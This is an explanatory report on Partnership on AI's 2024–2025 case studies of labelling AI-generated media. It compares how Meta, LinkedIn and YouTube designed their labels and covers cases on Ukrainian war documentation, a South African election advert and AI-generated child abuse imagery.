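# Partnership on AI's November 2024 case studies on direct disclosure of synthetic media

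## What Partnership on AI asked its supporters to report

Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit that writes guidance on the responsible use of AI. Technology companies and AI laboratories founded it with academic researchers and civil society groups, according to Kahn (2024), in *Labeling AI-generated content is not as easy as it seems*. It brings together more than 120 institutions, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly*.

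On 19 November 2024 PAI published five case studies on direct disclosure, its term for labels and other signals that show an audience how someone used AI in an image, a video or a recording. The cases came from Meta, Microsoft (writing about its subsidiary LinkedIn), the image-authentication company Truepic, the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, and two researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Google and two nonprofits, Code for Africa and Meedan, added three more in 2025.

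### The Framework and its supporters

All eight cases are about applying *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, which PAI launched in February 2023 and calls the Framework. The Framework defines synthetic media as images, video or audio that someone has generated or modified, commonly with AI. It focuses on material realistic enough for an average person to take as genuine. The Framework is voluntary, and PAI compares it to a constitution rather than a set of laws.

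Partnership on AI's recommendations address builders, creators and distributors. Builders, who include startups, open-source developers and academic researchers, make the tools. They should tell users what a tool can and cannot do, publish an acceptable use policy, and do their best to put machine-readable marks into the tool's output. Creators, who range from commercial studios to hobbyists and activists, make the media. They should be open about how they got consent from the people they depict, and should disclose synthetic elements, especially where an audience would otherwise misread the content. Distributors publish or host the media. They should disclose synthetic content from third parties when they detect it with confidence. Social media platforms should also look for harmful material and label it, rank it lower or remove it. One company can belong to several groups. Google, for instance,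 builds image generators and also runs YouTube.

Much of the wording is vague. Builders "take steps", for example, and platforms use "reasonable" methods. It would be hard to prove that a supporter had breached these terms, and PAI says it will not audit or certify anyone.

On joining, each supporter agreed to take part in PAI's meetings and to contribute a case example or analysis every year. PAI says it required all 18 supporters to submit an in-depth case study, and the published collection contains exactly one from each. Supporters may have shared more in private, but no yearly series was published, so readers cannot follow any one company from year to year.

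### From file to screen

Direct disclosure is anything a viewer or listener can perceive, such as a content label, a context note, a visible watermark or a spoken disclaimer. Indirect disclosure is in the file or its metadata, where software can read it but a person ordinarily can't. Platforms often depend on indirect disclosure to know what to label, so it helps to follow a single image through the whole process.

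DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator, automatically attaches a provenance record to each image it makes. The record, called Content Credentials, can include who made the content, when, and whether AI was involved. It follows C2PA, an open technical standard named after the body that maintains it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Microsoft co-founded the coalition in 2021, according to the company's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*. DALL·E 3 also signs the record cryptographically. The signature binds the record to the file, which, as Microsoft explains, makes later editing or tampering easier to detect.

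LinkedIn's software then reads the record and places a small "Cr" mark in the upper left corner of the image. According to Kahn, a user who clicks the mark sees a summary listing the tool or camera, who signed the credentials, the date and time they were signed, and whether AI generated all or part of the image. The record in the file is indirect disclosure, and the mark and summary are direct disclosure.

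In November 2024, only a few cameras and phones added credentials by default, and for video the system was still largely opt-in. Synthesia, which makes realistic AI avatars and supports the Framework, did not attach credentials to its videos by default. Its spokesperson told Kahn that the process took too much computing, that customers had shown little interest, and that the video encoders on many platforms stripped the credentials anyway. Anyone can also remove the metadata from a file. A viewer can therefore conclude very little from a missing mark, because the image may be a photograph or its record may have been lost along the way.

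When a mark is present, its signature shows who vouched for the record and helps reveal later changes, but it cannot show that the record was true to begin with. LinkedIn told PAI that a creator could enter false metadata and then sign it validly.

### Who reported, and when

The first round of cases, in March 2024, included ten from supporters and one that PAI wrote. They covered transparency, consent and the line between responsible and harmful uses. According to Partnership on AI's *Towards Responsible AI Content*, PAI narrowed the next round to direct disclosure because it considered the subject underexplored and crucial to synthetic media governance.

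The Framework's ten launch supporters, including Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok, wrote the March case studies. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined after the launch, according to Meedan, so the largest platforms appear only in the later releases.

On 8 October 2024, PAI published ten takeaways in *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content*, six weeks before it published the cases behind them. Several of the takeaways rely on reports from "one social media platform" or "one organization", so outside readers could not check them then. PAI published the five attributed cases on 19 November with five policy recommendations, which it also listed in its press release (Partnership on AI, 2024).

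PAI announced the Google, Code for Africa and Meedan cases in *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*, an undated post that most likely appeared in spring 2025. PAI had planned the final set for early 2025, and the post mentions recent moves in China and Spain to require labels on AI content, which both governments made public in March 2025. On 17 June 2025, Leibowicz and Cardona (2025) published the closing summary, *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, which draws recommendations from all 18 supporters' cases.

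PAI's website lists the November cases and the final three together as "Group 2", so readers could easily credit Google wrongly with a November 2024 case. The releases divide as follows.

| Contributor | Release | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19 November 2024 | Platform reporting on its own labels |
| Microsoft (LinkedIn) | 19 November 2024 | Platform reporting on its own labels |
| Truepic | 19 November 2024 | Vendor reporting on the use of its technology in the field |
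| Thorn | 19 November 2024 | Analysis of harmful content by a child-safety nonprofit |
| Stanford HAI researchers | 19 November 2024 | Analysis of harmful content by academics |
| Google | 2025, final release | Platform reporting on its own research and products |
| Code for Africa | 2025, final release | Analysis of an election advertisement by a nonprofit |
| Meedan | 2025, final release | Analysis of harmful content by a nonprofit, using its own tool |

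### The questionnaire

*Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the Stanford case by Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt, is the best guide to what PAI wanted to know. It prints PAI's 29 questions, in six parts, beside the answers.

PAI first asked about the purpose of disclosure. The Framework's stated goal is for disclosure to reduce speculation about content, resist manipulation and forgery, be accurate, and convey uncertainty without feeding more speculation. Respondents had to say whether they understood the goal that way, and what criteria Builders, Creators and Distributors should use to decide whether content needs a label.

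The form centred on one difficult real-world example. It could be content that should have carried a disclosure, or content that did carry one although the decision was difficult, perhaps because the threshold was uncertain or because nobody knew exactly how the image had changed. PAI then asked how the content was identified, what harm it could do, what impact labelling it or leaving it unlabelled had, and what the Builder, Creator or Distributor should have done differently.

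The later questions are more general. PAI asked about the risks of labelling too much and too little, and whether conditions such as an election year would change the answer. It asked whether the industry needs a single threshold for labelling and a shared visual language, and whether labelling all AI-generated or AI-modified media is useful. It also asked about the liar's dividend, the advantage someone gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake because fakes are common. PAI wanted to know whether there is a tipping point and how anyone would recognise it. The last part was about public education.

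The Stanford template is better than the one PAI used in the first round because it centres on a difficult example. The March 2024 template, Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media Case Study* (2024), had eight broad headings, such as "Challenge", "Obstacles" and "Benefits". Whether the case was a grey area was only a suggested question, which respondents could skip. PAI had said it wanted this kind of change in its own case study on election audio, where it wrote of moving companies past "high-level analysis" towards "detailed, thorny exploration" (Partnership on AI, 2024).

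The later Stanford version is no stricter about measurement than the March template, which required organisations to say whether they could measure how well their disclosure worked and how they defined success. The Stanford version has a question about impact, but it lists press coverage and community reactions, alongside user studies, as ways to assess it. None of its 29 questions covers what share of AI-generated posts on a platform gets a label, or how often the label is wrong.

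The eight cases are hard to compare question by question because the supporters did not all answer the same form. PAI posted a separate blank template for Google, Meta and Microsoft, so the three companies may have faced different questions from those in the Stanford case. Thorn's prompts, as published in Partnership on AI (2024), follow the older pattern almost word for word, including the question about the issue to which Thorn had applied the Framework's principles.

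The form also suited some respondents poorly. Stanford HAI neither makes nor hosts synthetic media, and Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt repeatedly noted that it had no institutional position and they were giving their own views. They called one question, about the goals of disclosure and the value of labelling everything, a "non sequitur" for child sexual abuse material, where the harm lies in making the image.

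### What the cases can establish

Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote about products they run. Truepic wrote about technology it supplies, including a project with Microsoft that documented more than 500 attacks in Ukraine, according to Partnership on AI's *How Truepic used disclosures to help authenticate cultural heritage imagery*. All four companies had a commercial interest in what they reported. Their cases still have value, but that interest affects which parts deserve trust.

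Self-reports are most useful for explaining a company's reasoning. Only Meta can say with authority why it dropped the wording "Made with AI" from its labels, and only LinkedIn knows which details of a C2PA record its staff argued over before deciding what to show. Admissions of problems are even more valuable, because a company has little to gain from inventing a failure. LinkedIn, for example, listed weaknesses in a standard that its own parent company helped to found. Claire Leibowicz, who led PAI's work on media integrity, praised that candour when she spoke to Kahn. But each company also chose its own example, and outsiders can't tell which harder ones it left out.

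To find out whether a label changes what people believe, a researcher has to compare people who saw the label with similar people who did not. A company can run and publish such an experiment, but the printed questionnaire does not require it to. PAI's own account of results has the same gap. Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025), the web edition of the closing summary, lists among the real-world effects of PAI's guidance a social media platform that was "empowered to explain synthetic media to audiences", but does not say whether those audiences understood the explanation.

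The outside analysts were not assessing their own labels, though Meedan found its material with Check, a tool it built for messaging apps, and so was partly reporting on its own product. The outside analyses also rest on limited evidence. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt drew on earlier Stanford research, press reports and court documents, and based their argument on three real incidents, which show how disclosure can fail to prevent harm but not how often it does. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt acknowledged that research ethics make it difficult to measure whether watermarks reduce demand for abuse imagery. Leibowicz and Cardona described their recommendations as PAI's own and the whole collection of cases as a "limited sample".

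Case studies cannot test compliance, which requires posting AI content and counting how much of it gets labelled. In October 2025 the publication Indicator reported such a test, using 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported a later audit of more than 200 images and videos, in which LinkedIn's labelling rate was 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

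The figures do not prove that any company misdescribed its practice to PAI, because both audits came well after the November 2024 cases and their test posts are not a sample of what ordinary users see. They do show how much a company's labelling can differ from its published policy. In June 2025, Leibowicz and Cardona had advised organisations only to "consider third-party verification for high-stakes applications". After the first audit, Leibowicz went further, telling Indicator that the results proved the need for "rigorous verification".

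## What Meta, LinkedIn and Google reported about their labels

Meta, LinkedIn and Google set out to label different things, so anyone checking a platform's labels first needs to know what it meant to label. Meta wanted to flag AI content in general. LinkedIn displays whatever provenance record comes with a file, including records from ordinary cameras. Google tried to reserve its prominent labels for content that could do harm by deceiving people.

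### Meta: "Made with AI" becomes "AI info"

Meta's label goes back to a video of President Biden with his granddaughter, which a Facebook user posted in May 2023. The video was edited to loop one moment so that it suggested inappropriate behaviour. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the video broke no rule because nobody had used AI to alter it. In February 2024 the Board recommended that Meta label AI-altered media that could mislead people, instead of removing it.

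Meta built something broader. From May 2024 it put "Made with AI" on content when the person posting it disclosed the use of AI, or when Meta's software found industry-standard AI markers in an image file. The editing or generating tool writes those markers. They show that AI was involved, but not whether the result could mislead anyone, which was the Board's concern.

Photographers soon objected. Many Photoshop tools triggered the label even when AI had changed 1% of the picture or less, according to the photography site PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash*. A scene made entirely in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had a better chance of avoiding the label than a retouched photograph did, because not every tool writes the markers.

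Relying on people to disclose their own AI use would not have solved this. According to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, the label on minor edits surprised many creators. In its October 2024 takeaways, Partnership on AI also cited an unnamed social media platform where many creators did not know they had done any AI editing that would call for a label.

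A label could also reduce a creator's audience. Claire Leibowicz of PAI told Kahn that, according to Meta's case, users often avoided posts with an AI tag, even when someone had only used AI to edit the picture or the post was a cartoon. This may be the most important finding in the case, because it means that a misplaced label harms the creator. But Kahn gives no figures, and some of those users might have disliked the posts anyway. A fair test would compare how users respond to the same posts with and without the tag.

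The November cases also described research into which uses of AI people want to know about. According to Partnership on AI (PAI), people cared about elections and current events, photorealistic content, and edits that show someone doing or saying something they never did. They cared less about colour correction and noise removal. PAI did not say whose research this was, but only Meta and Microsoft wrote about social platforms in that release, so it probably came from one or both. By this standard, "Made with AI" failed badly because it drew attention to the kind of edit people cared about least.

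In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which people could click for an explanation. It conceded that its labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations". That September, PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) pointed out that the same images still got the tag. The new wording was less accusatory but also less informative, since it did not distinguish a retouched portrait from a wholly artificial one.

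Meta changed its labels again in September 2024 to separate files whose markers show that AI created the content from files whose markers show that AI modified it. According to Meta's help page in early 2026, "AI info" appears on the post only for AI-created content. For AI-modified content, a reader has to open the post's options menu to find a note about the editing.

This change addressed the photographers' complaint but created another problem. The markers indicate whether AI created or modified an image, but not how serious a modification is. Using an AI tool to put a weapon in a politician's hand counts as a modification, as does removing dust from a landscape, so the labels for both edits now appear in the menu.

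### How often people opened Meta's label

Separately from its PAI case, Meta has published usage figures for the "AI info" label from 1 to 29 October 2024, shortly after the second change. Meta counts a "label view" each time an app displays the label on a screen, and a "label action" when a user interacts with it, such as by clicking to learn more.

| App | Label views | Label actions | Views per action |
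|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | over 380 billion | over 26 million | about 14,600 |
| Instagram | over 1 trillion | over 60 million | about 16,700 |
| Threads | over 150 million | over 480,000 | about 310 |

The last column shows views divided by actions. For Facebook, 380 billion views divided by 26 million actions gives roughly 14,600 views for each time someone used the label. The result is approximate because Meta rounded its totals.

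The ratio doesn't measure how many people noticed the label or what they took it to mean. Someone who scrolls past a labelled post without looking at it adds a view, and so does someone who sees "AI info", understands it and doesn't want to know more. The ratio does show that very few people opened the label, which matters because Meta's reasoning in July 2024 presented the click as the way to get more context.

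The results are similar when counting posts instead of views. Facebook had over 360 million labelled items with at least one view, and nearly 6 million with at least one action, or about one in sixty. On Instagram the share was about one in twenty-five. Meta called this "notable user engagement", which overstates it, since nobody touched the label on the great majority of items.

Threads was an outlier, with users opening the label around fifty times as often per view as Instagram users did. Meta offered no explanation. Threads is a far smaller service in these figures, and its mix of posts may be different. If the app's layout caused the difference, Meta could learn from it how to design the label elsewhere.

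### Meta's rules in 2026

By 2026 Meta relied on both detection and compulsory disclosure. People who post photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio on Facebook, Instagram or Threads may have to label it if someone made or altered it digitally, and may face penalties if they don't. Meta's examples include a realistic video of people walking around an outdoor market and a song with AI-generated vocals. The rule exempts a cartoon-style landscape and all images, however realistic, although Meta still labels an image when its software finds the right marker. A convincing fake photograph with no marker can therefore appear unlabelled without breaking this rule.

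The explanation behind the label is still vague. In May 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Instagram's optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*, it read "Content in this post may have been modified with AI". Readers can't tell from this whether AI made the whole picture or only smoothed a shadow.

Meta has since added a label for accounts. Instagram tested an optional "AI creator" tag, then announced on 31 August 2026 that it would rename the tag "AI-generated profile" and recommend undisclosed synthetic influencers less often, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026). The label is about who the account claims to be. Real people who edit their photographs with AI do not automatically need it, according to The Free Press Journal, so Instagram seems to have avoided repeating the mistake of 2024. Under separate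 rules for advertisements, Meta puts "AI info" on images that advertisers create or significantly edit with its own generative tools, or create or edit with other companies' AI tools.

Meta may have to change its labels again. In July 2026 it said it would sign the European Union's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which requires signatories to use specific labels, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI disclosure pact will reel in AI slop*.

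### LinkedIn: the "Cr" icon and the words behind it

LinkedIn avoided Meta's first mistake because its "Cr" icon doesn't indicate whether AI was used. The icon appears on any upload that contains Content Credentials, the signed record of a file's history. A photograph from a camera that adds these credentials gets the same icon as an image from DALL·E 3, and a viewer has to click the icon to tell them apart.

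The drawback of the "Cr" icon is that it means little to anyone who hasn't learned it. According to Kahn, LinkedIn told PAI that the symbol confused users. Someone who has seen AI labels on other platforms could easily mistake it for another AI label and distrust a genuine photograph.

LinkedIn also had to decide what to show users after they clicked on a label. Partnership on AI's *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media* describes engineers working out which technical details in a C2PA record would help an audience. LinkedIn cited Microsoft research in which small changes in wording, such as using "certified", "verified" or "signed by", significantly altered what people understood.

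The wording probably matters because "verified" can suggest that somebody checked the picture and found it true, while "signed by" is closer to what a signature can establish. Kahn reports that the words had different effects but not which one misled people least, which would be the most useful finding for another platform.

LinkedIn admitted other problems that are harder to fix with better wording, including low adoption. Alexandru Voica, Synthesia's head of corporate affairs, told Kahn that people would eventually distrust anything without credentials by default. Voica often posted videos of Synthesia avatars on LinkedIn, but none had the icon.

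LinkedIn also admitted that people could deliberately deceive its users. Someone could sign false metadata, or take a screenshot of LinkedIn's details panel, change the text and post the altered image on another site. Neither method requires breaking the cryptography. The altered screenshot looks official and readers can't check it, so making the panel clearer and more trusted would also make it more useful to forge.

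LinkedIn said in 2024 that it was "not yet possible to identify and label all AI-generated content", as quoted in MediaPost's *LinkedIn Begins Labeling AI-Generated Content*. In 2026 LinkedIn was still introducing the icon gradually, according to GDPRLocal's *LinkedIn Content Credentials*, and clicking it still showed much the same facts. The coalition behind the standard has grown, and Microsoft now says the wider network supporting Content Credentials has more than 6,000 members and affiliates. But membership is a poor measure of adoption, as Synthesia's videos show.

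Microsoft's research has since moved towards combining methods. Its 2026 report, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, evaluated 60 combinations of tools, including metadata, invisible watermarks and cryptographic signatures, according to CyberGuy's *Inside Microsoft’s AI content verification plan*. The researchers tested them against stripped metadata and subtle pixel changes, among other things. They concluded that no single method can prevent deception, and warned that a subtle edit can make real content seem fake or fake content seem real, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft outlines challenges in verifying AI-generated media*. Photographers on Meta's platforms had already made real content seem fake by accident, when light AI retouching led Meta to label their photos of real scenes "Made with AI".

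LinkedIn's most visible move in 2026 was a button, introduced in July, that lets readers report that a post "seems like AI slop", meaning low-quality AI content. The button doesn't rely on provenance data. The AI-detection company Pangram had flagged 40% of long posts on LinkedIn and 30% of short ones as fully AI-generated, according to Fortune (2026). Much of that content is text, which the "Cr" icon on images and videos doesn't identify. By late August, more than a million people had clicked the button (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). That is good evidence that readers are annoyed, but it doesn't show how often the posts they reported were AI-generated.

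### Google: the case against "AI or not"

Of the three companies, Google was the most sceptical about labels in its case study, published in 2025. It supports a prominent label where deceptive content carries a high risk of harm. For other content, it argued that a label showing only whether someone used AI can make people worse at judging what to trust, according to Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure*.

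Part of the argument is that when a platform labels some pictures as AI-generated, viewers may assume that the rest are authentic, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. That assumption is safe only if the platform catches nearly all AI-generated pictures, and none of these platforms does. A fake that the platform misses may be more convincing than it would be on a site without labels.

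Google also considered the liar's dividend, which grows when people become too suspicious of genuine evidence. Partnership on AI reports that Google weighed both this effect and the opposite one, in which people believe fakes, when it decided how prominent a label should be.

Another objection is that even perfect detection of AI would not show whether content is misleading. An old photograph of a flood is misleading if it is reposted as this morning's news, though it contains no AI, while an AI-generated diagram of the heart may be accurate. Google therefore wanted viewers to ask where content came from, how old it is and where else it has appeared, and to treat AI use as one fact among several.

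This is a good argument, but Google had reasons to like it. The company makes image and video generators, and a prominent AI label could put people off their output. PAI's account of the research covers the questions Google studied and the design decisions that followed, but does not give the number of participants or the size of the effects. Google asked for more research on how people understand disclosures, which suggests it did not consider the matter settled.

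The designs follow the argument fairly closely. In Google Search, "About this image" lets users look up more about a picture. YouTube asks creators to disclose realistic content if, for example, it makes a real person appear to say something they never said, or alters footage of a real place. Unrealistic content and minor edits are exempt. Under YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, a creator's disclosure added a label to the expanded description, which viewers saw only if they opened it. YouTube's own AI tools made the disclosure automatically for posts and Shorts.

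YouTube also reads Content Credentials. If a secure record shows that AI made an entire video, YouTube may put a label on the player or wording in the description, often with an "Info from" line that names the source that validated the record. Its "Captured with a camera" disclosure partly addresses the implied authenticity effect, because viewers can see positive evidence that footage is genuine instead of having to infer it from a missing AI label.

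In May 2026 YouTube moved closer to the kind of label Google had criticised, because the first question creators see on its upload form is now about the technology. Creators used to be asked whether their content was "altered or synthetic and seems real". They are now told to report "your use of AI", according to MiniMatters' *YouTube AI Content Labeling Update in May 2026* (2026). The examples are still mostly of realistic content, and YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* still requires disclosure only for realistic content and meaningful changes, though the list now includes AI-generated music when it is the main focus of a video.

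The same month, YouTube said it would start tagging videos that make significant use of AI, whether or not the creator discloses it, according to Gadget Review's *YouTube To Start Automatically Tagging Videos That Make ‘Significant’ Use of AI*. Google introduced a "How this ad was made" panel for advertisements in July 2026.

### Comparing the three designs

The table shows the designs for ordinary posts as they stood in 2026, with YouTube standing in for Google.

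| Platform | Trigger | What a viewer sees first | What a viewer can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | AI markers in the file, or the poster's disclosure | "AI info" if AI created the content, and no label on the post if markers show only editing | A general statement that AI may have modified the content |
| LinkedIn | Any C2PA record, from a camera or an AI tool | A small "Cr" icon | Tool or camera, signer, date, and whether AI made all or part |
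| YouTube | The creator's disclosure, a C2PA record, YouTube's own AI tools or automatic detection | A label on the player or wording in the description | The source of the information, where a C2PA record supplied it |

If a photographer removes a stranger from a wedding picture with an AI tool that records the edit, Instagram shows the AI label only in the post's menu. LinkedIn puts a "Cr" icon on the picture, and clicking it reveals that AI made part of the image. On YouTube, a comparable edit to a wedding video would probably count as minor and need no disclosure.

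They look less reasonable if the picture shows a protest and the stranger is a police officer. Instagram and LinkedIn would show the same thing as before, because the file contains the same kind of marker. Only YouTube's rule would treat the two edits differently, because it covers altered footage of real events. But YouTube relies first on the creator to disclose the edit, and a creator who removed the officer to deceive people has an incentive not to.

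## Cases from war, elections and child protection

The photographers in Truepic's case had good reason to disclose where their pictures came from, since they were recording war damage in Ukraine and wanted prosecutors and the public to believe them. Labels can do much less in the other four cases, and in the two on child abuse they cannot prevent the main harm.

### Photographs that need to be believed

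In March 2023 Truepic and Microsoft announced a pilot called Project Providence. It combined Truepic's camera software, which developers can build into their own apps, with Microsoft's Azure cloud service (Truepic, 2023). The software authenticates a picture when someone takes it. The system stores that record with the image and shows viewers the time, date, location and source. Truepic said viewers could also detect later changes to the image, according to PetaPixel's *Truepic and Microsoft are Piloting a New Cloud-Based Photo Authentication Platform* (2023).

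The users were a group associated with a Ukrainian nonprofit, Anti-Corruption Headquarters. They photographed damage to cultural heritage and national infrastructure in Kyiv and its suburbs, Kharkiv, Chernihiv, Mykolaiv and Sumy, to support legal accountability, advocacy and reconstruction. The United States Agency for International Development funded their programme.

The project went on to document more than 500 attacks. According to Partnership on AI, the records were meant to support prosecutors in accountability cases, but PAI names no prosecution or ruling that relied on them. The number of attacks recorded is little indication of how useful the records were in court. Stanford researchers Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt listed it as an open research question which provenance technologies courts have accepted as reliable, and on what grounds.

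An intact record can support the claim that a picture of a ruined museum was taken in a certain place on a certain day. Even if a court trusts the system completely, the record can't identify who fired the missile or rule out that someone rearranged the rubble before the picture was taken.

Truepic concluded from the project that genuine media need disclosure as well as synthetic media. The case for this is strong in wartime, when someone accused of shelling a church can dismiss the photograph as a fake. Labels on other people's AI images don't rebut that claim, so the photographer needs evidence that the photograph is genuine. Leibowicz and Cardona adopted the idea in PAI's closing recommendations, which call for provenance context on all types of content, "including authentic material".

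The argument is also very convenient for Truepic, which sells the software that would supply the evidence and could market it for every camera if every genuine photograph needed a record. But if viewers come to distrust anything without credentials, as Synthesia's Alexandru Voica predicted, they may doubt a bystander whose ordinary phone holds the only footage of an attack.

Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, has since put the "cr" mark on its news, sport, children's and archive material. One of its producers said that audiences could now quickly tell this material from synthetic content. For archive footage shot before the C2PA standard existed, the mark can show that Suspilne vouches for the film, but it can't provide a record from the original camera.

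### The burning flag

Code for Africa wrote about a political advertisement that caused a national row. On 5 May 2024, just over three weeks before South Africa's general election, the Democratic Alliance (DA), then the main opposition party, released a 30-second video. In it, the national flag burns as a narrator asks voters to imagine the ruling African National Congress (ANC) in coalition with two other parties. The video then runs backwards until the flag is whole again, and a caption asks people to vote DA.

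President Cyril Ramaphosa, who led the ANC, called the advertisement "despicable" and "treasonous", according to ABC News' *A campaign ad by a South African party showing a burning flag*. The state broadcaster, SABC, refused to air it. Burning the flag is legal in South Africa, so Ramaphosa's use of "treasonous" was rhetorical.

Partnership on AI has described the video inconsistently. When it announced the case, it called the video "AI-generated" and attributed the controversy to the party's use of generative AI tools. In its summary of the case, it called the flag "computer generated" but referred to an "AI-manipulated video" in the title.

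"Computer generated" is a safer description of the flag than "AI generated". During the campaign, people asked the watchdog Media Monitoring Africa whether the flag was AI and whether the DA should have declared it. The watchdog asked a senior executive at a large digital advertising company, who replied that an AI version would have been "considerably better" and that this was the work of "stock-standard animation tools". Daily Maverick's *As the elections draw near, it's time to ask political parties* (2024) reported the exchange, from which the watchdog concluded that the party had apparently used computer animation and had not burned a real flag. The columnist Saunderson-Meyer also described a computer-generated paper flag in *No need to flag the DA*.

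This evidence is weak, because the executive is unnamed and judged by eye, and "computer-generated" doesn't exclude AI. But PAI offers no evidence for its claim about generative AI.

The difference matters for Code for Africa's recommendation of full disclosure for all AI-generated or edited content. If an animator made the flag with ordinary software, a rule about AI would not have applied to it, and an "AI-generated" label would have been false. PAI's Framework would still cover the video, because its definition of synthetic media allows for other tools.

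PAI also argued that a label could have reduced the backlash by helping viewers separate fact from AI-generated media and focus on the party's message. This assumes that people were angry because they thought the fire was real, but the public criticism suggests that they were angry for other reasons.

Thuli Madonsela, a former public protector, wrote that she fully understood the intention but that the party should have chosen another metaphor. The advocate Sechaba Zaza Mamoepa objected to burning the flag "or depicting an image" of it burning, according to TimesLIVE's *‘The alternative to being rescued is dying’* (2024). Tokyo Sexwale, a former provincial premier, condemned burning it "physically or on social media". The criminologist Witness Maluleka said the party should not have done it "even though they didn't burn a real flag", according to The Citizen's *DA’s flag advert is up in flames*.

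The official objections were similar. SABC said the advertisement encouraged damage to national symbols. In the Presidency's *President condemns undermining of the national flag for party political gain*, Ramaphosa complained about the abuse of the flag for party purposes and did not mention deception or AI.

These are the views of public figures and institutions, and some ordinary viewers may well have believed that the DA set fire to a real flag. A caption saying that the burning was animated would have corrected them, but it probably would not have answered Madonsela or Maluleka, who objected to the symbolism.

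The DA saw the outrage as a free way to spread its message, whereas PAI treats it as a distraction from that message. Helen Zille, who chaired the party's federal council, answered critics two days after the launch in *Are you a burner or a builder?* (Zille, 2024). She wrote that the symbolism had "elicited the predicted response" and that "controversy helps drive our message". The party's leader, John Steenhuisen, claimed more than 4 million online views.

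SABC's ban did little to stop this. The advertisement ran on other platforms, and the SABC talk station SAFM invited listeners to discuss it. One listener complained to the broadcasting regulator that the station was giving the DA free publicity. The regulator's complaints committee dismissed her case. In the committee's reasons, Masipa (2024, *Bertha Kgokong v SABC SAFM*) recorded SABC's uncontradicted account that most callers had sharply criticised the advertisement.

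Code for Africa's other recommendations don't depend on the flag. It wanted newsrooms to train staff in generative AI, update their policies and be more open with audiences about their editorial standards. It also argued that institutions, rather than audiences, should be responsible for interpreting AI content. The principle is reasonable, but labelling every AI edit is a poor way to apply it, as Meta's trouble with retouched photographs showed.

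Early in the same election campaign, someone reported a manipulated video in which Donald Trump appeared to endorse a South African party. This was a better example of a video that needed a label, because the harm depended on viewers believing the endorsement was real. However, its maker had no reason to label it.

Such clips seem to have been rare. Van Damme, Findlay and Cornelissen (2024), in *Generative AI and Its Influence on South Africa’s 2024 Elections*, found few examples of generative AI and no sign that AI disinformation significantly affected the result. They suggested that public awareness of deepfakes and a trusted, independent press may have helped. But they warned that WhatsApp, which nearly everyone in the country uses, can carry fakes beyond the reach of platform moderators, fact-checkers and social media analysts. A count of visible cases could miss those fakes.

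### Meedan and private messages

Meedan's case study examines this blind spot. Meedan worked with three regional organisations to study harmful content about women and gender in South Asia. They used Check, which connects people on services such as WhatsApp with journalists and civil society groups who can investigate suspicious items. The partners found that some of the misleading content had synthetic components.

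Partnership on AI concluded that disclosure could have helped the researchers identify the synthetic content sooner. That is probably right, but people who make misleading content to attack women are unlikely to label it as synthetic. A marker that the generating tool adds automatically is more promising, provided it survives forwarding from phone to phone.

Meedan asked platforms to improve their monitoring and screening, give researchers more data, work more closely with local organisations, and create local channels for escalating harmful content. These measures would help even when a fake has no label, since a local partner may understand an insult or threat that a distant moderator would miss.

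### Why a label cannot prevent abuse imagery

A label on a misleading election video can only help after a viewer sees the video and before they believe it. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt argued that this is too late for AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The harm begins when someone creates the image, regardless of what later viewers believe about it.

The child protection case study describes three incidents. In February 2024, pupils at a Beverly Hills middle school made and shared fake nude images of 16 classmates, and the school later expelled five pupils. In Wisconsin, prosecutors alleged that a man sent AI-generated abuse images to a 15-year-old boy. He had told the boy that AI made them, but this disclosure did not protect the boy. In North Carolina, a court sentenced a man to 40 years in prison for offences that included making AI-altered abuse images of real children. There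 was no indication that he had shared the AI images, and if he had not, nobody else would have seen a label on them.

Some makers also have reasons to avoid a label. A pupil who wants to humiliate a classmate will usually want the picture to look real, and a blackmailer needs a credible threat. Some other offenders might welcome a label because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that it reduces their legal risk. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt pointed out that disclosure would then create a perverse incentive to make the material.

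According to the child protection case study, labels may still help a child shown in a fake nude image, because classmates or parents who know it is fake may be less likely to punish or shame the child. But people still blame victims for having posted the ordinary photographs that someone else misused.

The stronger argument for disclosure is that investigators who know an image shows no real child can spend their time looking for real victims. In the United States, platforms report suspected abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. Its CyberTipline receives tens of millions of reports a year. The standard report form now has a "Generative AI" checkbox, but its value depends on platforms ticking it accurately and consistently.

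A ticked "Generative AI" box is not enough to set priorities, because it can mean either a wholly invented child or an altered picture of a real child who may need help. Meta's "AI info" label at first did not make this distinction either, but a misunderstanding has far worse consequences in child protection.

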